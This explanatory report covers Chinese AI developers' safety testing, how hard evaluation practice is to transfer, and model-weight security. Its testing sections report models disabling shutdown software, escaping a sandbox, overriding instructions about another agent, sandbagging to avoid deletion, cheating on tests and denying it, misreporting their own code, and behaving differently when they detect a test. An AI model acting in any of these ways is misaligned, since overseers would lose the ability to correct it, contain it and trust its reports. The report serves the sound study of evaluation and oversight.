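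The commitments matter because they brought in DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had stayed out of the Seoul agreement. They also give outsiders something to check. A company that red-teams every important model, as it promised, could publish at least a summary, but SemiAnalysis's count suggests that few have published one.

The nearest thing to a Chinese safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts a model into one of three zones for each risk, such as cyberattack, biological weapons or the model copying itself. In the green zone, the developer can release the model with routine monitoring. In the yellow, the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control who uses the model, and in the red, the developer should suspend development or deployment. Neither organisation can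 make Alibaba or Moonshot follow these rules, but a Chinese company that wanted a framework could now adapt a domestic one.

TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new unit at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on the same level as the company's main AI research group. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok. But the unit grew out of a data team, and the work TechNode describes is gathering, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Good data can make a model safer, and a senior safety manager may be able to influence a launch. However, the description doesn't include red-teaming or dangerous-capability tests, so the new department is weak evidence that ByteDance has adopted either.

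Moonshot has gone a little further on cybersecurity. In late October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the company was limiting the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks. These limits don't restrict anyone who downloads the weights of its leading model, Kimi K3.

### What independent testers found

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai published its weights on 16 June 2026. It scored models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points behind would solve about one in eleven. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cyberattack ability.

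GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker. It would help a user develop attacks on software, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. CAISI did find it potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, both for users trying to talk it out of its restrictions and for attackers planting instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI finished on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, so its findings could inform the next release but not this one.

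American and British government testers jointly ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target computer, the worst outcome tested, whereas the most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on 20 tasks on average. K3 scored 32.2% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, presumably because lesser successes also earn points.

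So an open-weight model can be close to the frontier overall but well behind it in a particular dangerous skill. But K3 caused a different kind of trouble in August, when it got around a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing models) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The K3 result also gives little reassurance about GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested that model on 100 tasks drawn at random from an internal benchmark, and Willison (2026) quotes the results. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's restricted model. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the test, and a gap of two percentage points on 100 tasks could easily be chance. It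 matters more that this ability appeared in Z.ai's models between June and August.

Fangcun AI, a Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October to test whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. Fangcun took no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) says it is unusual for a Chinese group to publicly assess a Chinese model in this way.

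The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. However, when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, which suggests that careful instructions can prevent much of this behaviour if users think to write them. But in another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory despite an instruction not to interfere. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

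Concordia AI tracks many models over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, soon after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The new version's methods may explain some of that rise, but together with the other tests, the increase suggests that the models' abilities are growing faster than the protections around them.

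### What Chinese rules require

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The assessment covers illegal content, discrimination and privacy. Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* notes that a substantial part of the CAC's safety tests checks whether a model fits the Communist Party's definition of safety. China completed its first national standards on AI security in 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, they also focus on current harms rather than new risks from frontier models.

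These rules mostly govern services, content and the behaviour of agents. As Antipov notes, no rule yet requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore meet all its legal duties in China and still publish the weights of a model it hasn't tested for such capabilities.

Official guidance has moved closer to the leading developers' concerns. A safety framework drawn up under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 already acknowledged that a future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Version 3.0, from September 2026, adds AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers, get around safeguards or break out of isolated environments. Anthropic's researchers would recognise all of these risks.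 But the framework sets no compulsory thresholds, so it doesn't force companies to change their practices.

The rules for agents are more concrete. Joint guidelines that the CAC issued in May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines also leave the final decision with the user. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

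It is uncertain how far China's leaders share the worry about losing control of AI. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. It adds that neither the speech nor other policy signals show whether Beijing means the same thing by loss of control as safety researchers elsewhere do.

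The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, does much of the testing. It assessed 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek) and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that testers without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get around their restrictions, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

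These are serious tests with unflattering results, so CAICT is doing more than certifying that domestic companies are safe. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. Customers can't use them to avoid the two high-risk models, and journalists can't ask the companies about the results. INPO also kept its grades for American nuclear plants secret, but it had the backing of a strong regulator.

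CAICT's November 2025 report on AI safety also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT thought it would be very harmful but was unlikely to happen soon. The report left out biological and nuclear risks. Three months later, CAICT added a section on frontier safety to its own benchmark, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a separate state-led benchmark that addresses more familiar problems, such as data leaks and made-up facts.

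In October 2026 the government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes, the draft would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict those that look for security flaws. If interpreted strictly, the controls might stop a company from publishing a model like GLM-5.3, but Concordia AI expects them to leave open-weight releases largely unaffected.

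### How long each practice took to arrive

By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind American models in general ability and four months behind in cyberattack ability.

How long restricted release took to reach Chinese developers depends on the starting point. OpenAI first held back a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019, seven and a half years before Z.ai did. But nobody expected Chinese developers to copy that release when their own models were weaker. A fairer starting point is Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a machine-compiled digest, shows that Mythos was closed to China by 25 April 2026. Z.ai announced its own restrictions 111 days later.

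| | First American date | First Chinese date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability of GLM-5.2 | December 2025 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Cyberattack ability of GLM-5.2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Restricted release of a strong hacking model | By 25 April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | At least 3½ months |
| Joint safety commitments by companies | July 2023 | December 2024 | 17 months |
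| Safety framework from any organisation that trains models | September 2023 | July 2025 | 22 months |
| Safety framework from a company | September 2023 | None by July 2026 | At least 33 months |

Restricted release spread about as fast as the ability that made it necessary. In the earlier formula, the practice lag P and the capability lag C are about equal, since both run from Mythos to GLM-5.3. Anthropic restricted Mythos from the start, so the unguarded period P − H − C is roughly zero. But the formula only works if a precaution stays in place once adopted. Z.ai's main precaution lasted about two weeks by design, and the unguarded period began when the weights became public.

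Chinese developers have taken much longer to adopt safety frameworks, even though these only require a company to write and publish a document. The research on technology transfer suggested the reverse, that companies would adopt documents early and accept costly delays late. One reason may be that Chinese companies felt less of the pressure that produced the rush before the Paris summit. Most of them never signed the Seoul commitments, and their government asks for registrations and content tests instead. A company may also see little point in publishing thresholds when a regulator could later hold it to them.

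The capability lag may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A longer lag gives Chinese developers more time to prepare precautions before their models reach a given ability. The extra time helps only if developers use it for that purpose, and a company short of chips may use the ones it has to catch up instead.

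### Real learning or thin compliance?

The best evidence of real learning comes from Z.ai, which measured a dangerous ability, published the result and then changed its release plans. Its announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations. The newsletter Inferential Gap sees the influence of American AI leaders in an essay by Tang, apparently Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder. Tang mentions delayed releases in the United States and safety ideas from American labs, and argues that a technology powerful enough to change civilisation can't last unless it is safe.

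A more sceptical reading is that Z.ai copied the part of the American approach that required the least sacrifice. A two-week wait loses few customers, and describing a model as almost too dangerous to release is good advertising. As far as anyone can tell, the company also kept to its open-release timetable regardless of its final test results. SemiAnalysis's count and the lack of company frameworks fit this reading.

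Neither reading fits every Chinese developer or every kind of risk. According to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, CAICT tested agents in the second quarter of 2026 and found their content mostly under control but high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. The CAC has required companies to test content for years. Chinese developers therefore seem able to run a demanding safety process when they need it to get a product approved, so a general lack of skill or interest is a poor explanation for the missing tests.

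Voluntary practice has moved furthest on cyberattacks, perhaps because Z.ai was already training models to find flaws and so had people who could test for them. Biology is further from Z.ai's engineers' work, and GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Z.ai's next few releases should show how much it has learned. If it again waits for its test results when a rival is about to publish, or holds back weights because the results are bad, it will have kept up the practice under pressure. If every delay lasts two weeks and ends the same way, the delays are probably a routine part of the launch and don't depend on the test results.

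## Which parts of AI safety testing are hard to copy?

In August 2026, Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability and then delayed releasing the weights. Another developer could download much of what it would need to do the same, because software for running tests and many sets of test questions are free. Getting a trustworthy result is harder, because several steps depend on skill, private information or specialists whom few companies employ.

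### One test from start to finish

Britain's AI Security Institute runs a test called The Last Ones, in which an AI agent tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted, got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, and all 32 in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

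To produce numbers like these and act on them, testers have to get through seven steps.

| Step | What a newcomer can copy | What it must learn or get access to |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Lists of risks in published frameworks | Knowledge of what attackers find hard, and records of past misuse |
| Writing tasks | Public benchmarks and datasets | Unpublished tasks by skilled hackers or biologists |
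| Elicitation | Open-source test software and published settings | A sense of when the model could do better |
| Comparing with people | Published human scores | Skilled volunteers, and time to test them |
| Grading | Automatic marking | An eye for cheating and false passes |
| Interpreting the result | Other companies' thresholds | Judgement about what a score means outside the test |
| Deciding on release | Framework templates, and open safeguard models that screen requests | Authority to delay a launch |

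A company can quickly copy a list of threats from leading developers' frameworks. It takes longer to work out which part of an attack a model might make easier, since that depends on what attackers already struggle with. Developers learn some of what to test for when things go wrong. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had seen in its own long-running agents, and found that agents that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. Outside testers generally can't do the same because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users' conversations are private. A late entrant with a popular chatbot has its own records, but if people mostly download its model, the company never sees most of what they do with it.

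Public test questions are easy to get, but they may have been in a model's training data, and the developer can choose which scores to report. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests that were missing from DeepSeek's own report, including a software engineering test whose tasks are not public. CAISI had committed to a set of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

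The format of a question can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared identical items in multiple-choice and open-ended form and found that the format shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The items covered subjects such as bias and flattery, not weapons. Still, a new team that switched to multiple choice because it is easier to mark could change its results without noticing.

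### Elicitation

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores depend on the effort testers put in. The researchers, mostly at UK AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual. When a model's working memory filled up, it could replace its earlier work with a summary and carry on. It could also submit up to 999 answers per question.

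| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
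| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains are uncertain by more than ten points either way, and the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. But the results show that more effort matters a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others, and a new team might not know in advance which kind of test it has.

Retries made an even bigger difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The published gains imply that the models got about 24% of the questions right with their first answer. This rose to about 33% with retries, and to about 50% if the tester also told them after each try whether they were right. A novice team that accepted the first answers would have reported about half the score that a more persistent team would have.

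The fairer figure depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, so a cyber test should allow retries with feedback. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days to learn that a step failed, and may not know why.

Cyber tests are especially sensitive to the budget. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased by roughly the same amount with every doubling:

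success rate = starting rate + k × log₂(token budget ÷ starting budget)

UK AISI illustrates the danger of testing with too few tokens using a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, that amount is about 5.4 percentage points. If a company restricts any model that succeeds 20% of the time, a team that stopped testing at 10 million tokens would measure about 17.5% and allow the release, even though the model would reach 20% at about 14 million.

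Running too few attempts can mislead a team in the same way. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%, a team that runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. With three attempts, the chance that all of them fail is still 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and with ten it is 3%.

A newcomer can copy much of this. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and ran the main experiment on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source test software. Knowing when to stop a test is harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the oldest and newest of five models, both stopped improving on The Last Ones before they ran out of tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A score can also level off because the tester's tools limit the model, and a graph of the scores isn't enough to tell which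 explanation is right.

Differences in elicitation can hide progress between models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on certain agent tasks, elicitation changed results much more than the model version did. A company that tested its new model less skilfully than the old one could therefore conclude that the new one was less dangerous.

### Human comparisons and grading

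To interpret a model's results, testers need a good idea of how people perform on the same tasks. Completing 22 out of 32 steps means little unless they know how far a person would get. UK AISI describes its cyber tasks by the experience they require, from apprentice level to an expert with ten years in the field. Other testers measure how long a skilled person takes on each task, then report the task length at which a model's success rate drops below half.

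For biology, the best comparison is a controlled trial like the one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien calls such studies strong signals of real-world risk but notes that they take a long time, which makes them hard to fit in before a launch. A late entrant can borrow published human scores, but only if it uses the same tasks.

Hacking is one of the easier abilities to grade, because an agent either finds a hidden piece of text on the target computer or doesn't. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a UK AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 found the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research, while taking the test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). A marking script may count answers obtained this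 way as correct and overstate the model's skill. An experienced tester would reject the score and want to know how the model found the key.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests are also getting harder to trust because models increasingly recognise them. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

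*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a testing lab in Singapore, found that Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to nearly matching American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives the lab's scores: 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with nearly 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Neo Research used a popular test by Anthropic that puts models in fictional situations. Some models' training data may have included descriptions of this test, so the scores could be lower on a new one.

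Models can behave better or worse in tests, so a tester cannot treat every result as a best case. In simulated robot tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from the true one.

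A small experiment on Anthropic's models fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one sentence telling the model it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and this comparison used one environment, so the exact figures may not hold up.

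Testers can check a model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested, but this method is becoming less effective. O'Brien cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% of tests and mentioned being tested in 11% of interactions.

Anthropic therefore also examines what happens inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this method linked awareness of a test to a real choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A late entrant has full access to its own model, but it needs researchers who can interpret the model's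 internals.

Experienced testers sometimes decide that they have learned too little from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. A team that was less experienced, or that wanted to please a client, might have reported a pass.

### From a score to a decision

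UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. If both versions were equally able, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. So the improvement was probably real, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model. A company that had tested only the earlier version would have based its decision on an out-of-date result.

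Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and the danger also depends on who monitors the model and how the company responds to a warning. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, but its point matters for late entrants because a short outside test just before launch is the easiest kind to buy.

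A safety test is useful only if someone can act on the result. OpenAI paused its staff's use of a new long-running model after incidents inside the company, and rebuilt the safeguards before resuming. A late entrant can hire people who would recommend such a pause, but its executives still have to accept the delay.

### What a test costs

The computing is surprisingly cheap. UK AISI's cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and none cost more than $60. The set of cyber tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 tasks, with five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, that comes to

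71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550

for each model, or about $21,000 if every attempt cost the maximum. Irregular, a security company that worked with UK AISI, paid close to $100 an attempt on some of its hardest tasks.

People cost much more. Suppose a company pays three security experts $1,000 a day each to provide a human comparison, and they all spend a day on each of 71 tasks. That comes to $213,000. The company can reuse the comparison for later models, but only until the tasks become too easy for them.

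Several people in China's AI industry argue that American chip restrictions make AI less safe by leaving developers with fewer resources for testing (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). They want the restrictions lifted, so they have an interest in saying this. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to stop a company from running one set of cyber tests. It could limit a company that tests every version of a model at length, since chips being used for testing can't be used for training or for paying customers.

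Dangerous tests also need secure computers. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, using internet access that the testers had given them. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, after several teams had worked on the problem with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI was already among the most experienced testers in the world and had not foreseen the problem, so a newcomer with a copy of the same test probably would not have foreseen it either.

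### Where the skilled people are

Few people do AI safety testing. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from a combined 400 in 2022. These figures are rough and more than a year old, and only some of the 600 test models for dangerous abilities.

Testers also learn a lot on the job. UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years, which gave its staff far more practice than a company gets from testing its own few models. But Graylin and colleagues argue that organisations that train advanced models, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, gain expertise that outside testers can't easily match. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a testing system that covers hundreds of benchmarks.

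China is producing many more safety researchers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a visit in July 2026, cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers increase from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. The host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. Many of the Chinese papers closely resemble Western work on topics such as deception, self-copying and models' ability to recognize when they are being tested. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and files a daily report.

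Published ideas reach China almost at once. Practical experience may not reach Chinese AI companies as easily, because the country's safety researchers mostly work at universities, where a professor can publish an excellent paper on deception without ever seeing an unreleased model. China also lacks the independent nonprofits, such as METR, that do much of the testing in the West. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying rules and not as a research priority of their own.

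A new training hub could help bring the two groups together. The podcast's host attended its launch at Tsinghua University's College of AI, where speakers said they hoped to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. Safety researchers from different organisations share workspace at these hubs, and newcomers learn from them. The speakers counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide. Tsinghua plans to send students abroad and invite foreign researchers to stay, and tacit knowledge usually spreads through such exchanges. The hub is too new to have changed how any company tests its models.

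Some of this contact already happens in Singapore. Clement Neo, the founder of Neo Research, belongs to SASH, the city's safety hub. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Neo alongside people from Alibaba, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Anthropic. A meeting can't replace months of joint work, but a tester in Shanghai can learn there whom to ask when a result looks odd.

Hiring from the leaders is faster, but it doesn't always work. Anthropic and xAI both began with people from leading laboratories, yet Anthropic came top of the Future of Life Institute's index and xAI got an F. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Jack Clark, had helped write OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, and Amanda Askell, another of the report's authors, soon joined. In 2023, xAI recruited most of its founding team from leading laboratories, including OpenAI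 and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Elon Musk, had co-founded OpenAI.

The two groups had done different work. Anthropic's founders included people who had led safety and policy at OpenAI, and they moved together, so they already knew how to work with one another. xAI's founders were mostly experts in building models. It had a well-known safety researcher, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser, but one adviser can't replace a team. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety, so they might have built a strong testing team even if they had had to learn from scratch. With only two companies, we can't separate the effects of what their people knew and what their leaders wanted. But xAI's record shows that hiring from the best laboratories isn't enough to transfer their safety practices.

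### Can AI agents do the testing?

Late entrants may need fewer skilled people if AI agents can do the skilled work. Much of testing consists of writing software, and the models that make testing urgent are good at that. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model writes software that helps a weaker one use its abilities. The strong model gets a random 2% of the test questions to practise on and tries to raise the weaker model's score on the whole test. This automates part of elicitation, but someone still has to supply questions with reliable answers.

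Test environments for agents can also be mass-produced. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a method that produced 1,148 working simulated networks from 287 different attack chains. UK AISI used two simulated networks in its published tests of Mythos Preview, though it presumably designed them with much more care. The study ran Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the new networks, so independent researchers can now test Chinese models on a scale that would once have required a large team.

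But each model got only one attempt, limited to one hour, at each network under each set of conditions. The study also counted a refusal as a failure. That makes sense for learning what an ordinary user could do with a model, but it understates the danger of an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove its refusals. Someone still has to notice such choices and decide whether they suit the threat.

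Automatic graders can be more accurate than a hurried human reviewer. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 through a set of cheating tests, the graders flagged some of its work, and peralice, after a quick reading, took the flags for false alarms caused by bugs. A closer look showed that the graders were right and that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. A team with less time or curiosity might have dismissed the flags.

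Developers also risk relying on the model they are testing. O'Brien notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the tools used to evaluate them, and that a model with bad aims could sabotage such tools. A late entrant could use another company's model instead. However, the strongest American models may refuse to help with realistic attacks, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in to its systems. Chinese open-weight models are more willing to help, which testers find both useful and worrying.

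Automation should help most with cyber tests, where a computer can build the task, run the attack and check whether it worked. It helps much less with biology tests, because software alone can't test whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory.

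## Do security practices spread differently from safety testing?

Unlike some safety testing, protecting a model from theft doesn't require biologists. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, so late entrants might learn it faster than they learn safety testing.

Late entrants' security matters to everyone else because a thief has reason to target the worst-guarded of several similar models. Theft also nearly eliminates the capability lag, since the thief gets a finished model without spending years catching up.

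### What it takes to guard a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, most of which attackers had already used against real systems. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Good security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief can take the weights from any poorly guarded machine that holds a copy.

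A developer usually starts by limiting access to its model's weights. It keeps them on a few central servers and lets staff run the model through software that makes copying difficult. It can also cut those servers off from outside networks. It can guard against its own employees by checking their backgrounds, logging what they do with the weights and requiring two people to approve sensitive steps. It also has to check what it buys, since a supplier's software, chips or even air conditioners could let an attacker in.

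RAND describes five security levels and defines each by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Restricted access, a second login check besides the password, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
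| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, software that resists copying, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the weights, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection like that for top-secret material, eight layers |

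In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A late entrant that wants to copy the highest levels therefore has no agreed set of measures to follow.

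The limit on how fast data can leave shows why experts disagree. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a thief with a slow connection needs a long time:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. If data can leave at only 10 kilobytes a second, copying them takes more than six years. But a popular chatbot might send out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. A thief who could use all that capacity would finish in under six days. Limiting the rate of outgoing data therefore works much better for a model that only a few researchers use than for one that serves the public.

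### What late entrants have promised and shown

Stelling and colleagues scored the security measures that companies describe in their safety frameworks. Amazon scored highest at 74%, compared with 49% for Microsoft and 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta scored 10%, and xAI and Naver scored zero. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses, and it checks some of its protections with mathematical proofs. It already sells cloud computing to customers who care about security, so it could apply that experience to AI.

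Companies did better at saying what their security should achieve. G42 scored 90% for tying security goals to a model's abilities, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 10%. Meta's two scores show that it set a clear goal but said little about how to reach it.

Outside audits could show whether a company that says little about its security still protects its model weights well. But only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside verification of their security, and each scored 25% for it.

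The best-known leaks began with outsiders who had legitimate copies. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an early-access customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. Strong security on the companies' own servers wouldn't have prevented either leak.

More recent failures at newer developers were more basic. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Another security company, GitGuardian, found that an xAI employee had published a key that gave access to private and unreleased models. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked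 on 30 April. The key let people use the models but not download them, and there is no public evidence that either company lost its weights. Still, even level 1 includes control over who can reach sensitive data.

Leading developers haven't always followed the basics either. A speaker from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works on level 5 security, said in the FAR.AI talk *Security* that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. RAND's level 2 prohibits this. Publicly known failures also don't reliably show which developers are most secure, because skilled attackers often go unnoticed for years.

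### Why the lower levels should spread

A company can buy much of what the first two security levels require. RAND advises companies with small security budgets to rely on existing products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new weaknesses. A start-up that rents computers from a large cloud provider gets guarded buildings and well-tested login systems without building them. Safety testing also takes judgment, such as recognizing when a model could do better on a biology test, and a late entrant can't buy that judgment in the same way.

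Security also has established standards that a customer or government can ask for by name. RAND's security level 3 includes a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and level 4 includes the strictest requirements that US agencies set for ordinary cloud services. Auditors already know how to check both sets of requirements.

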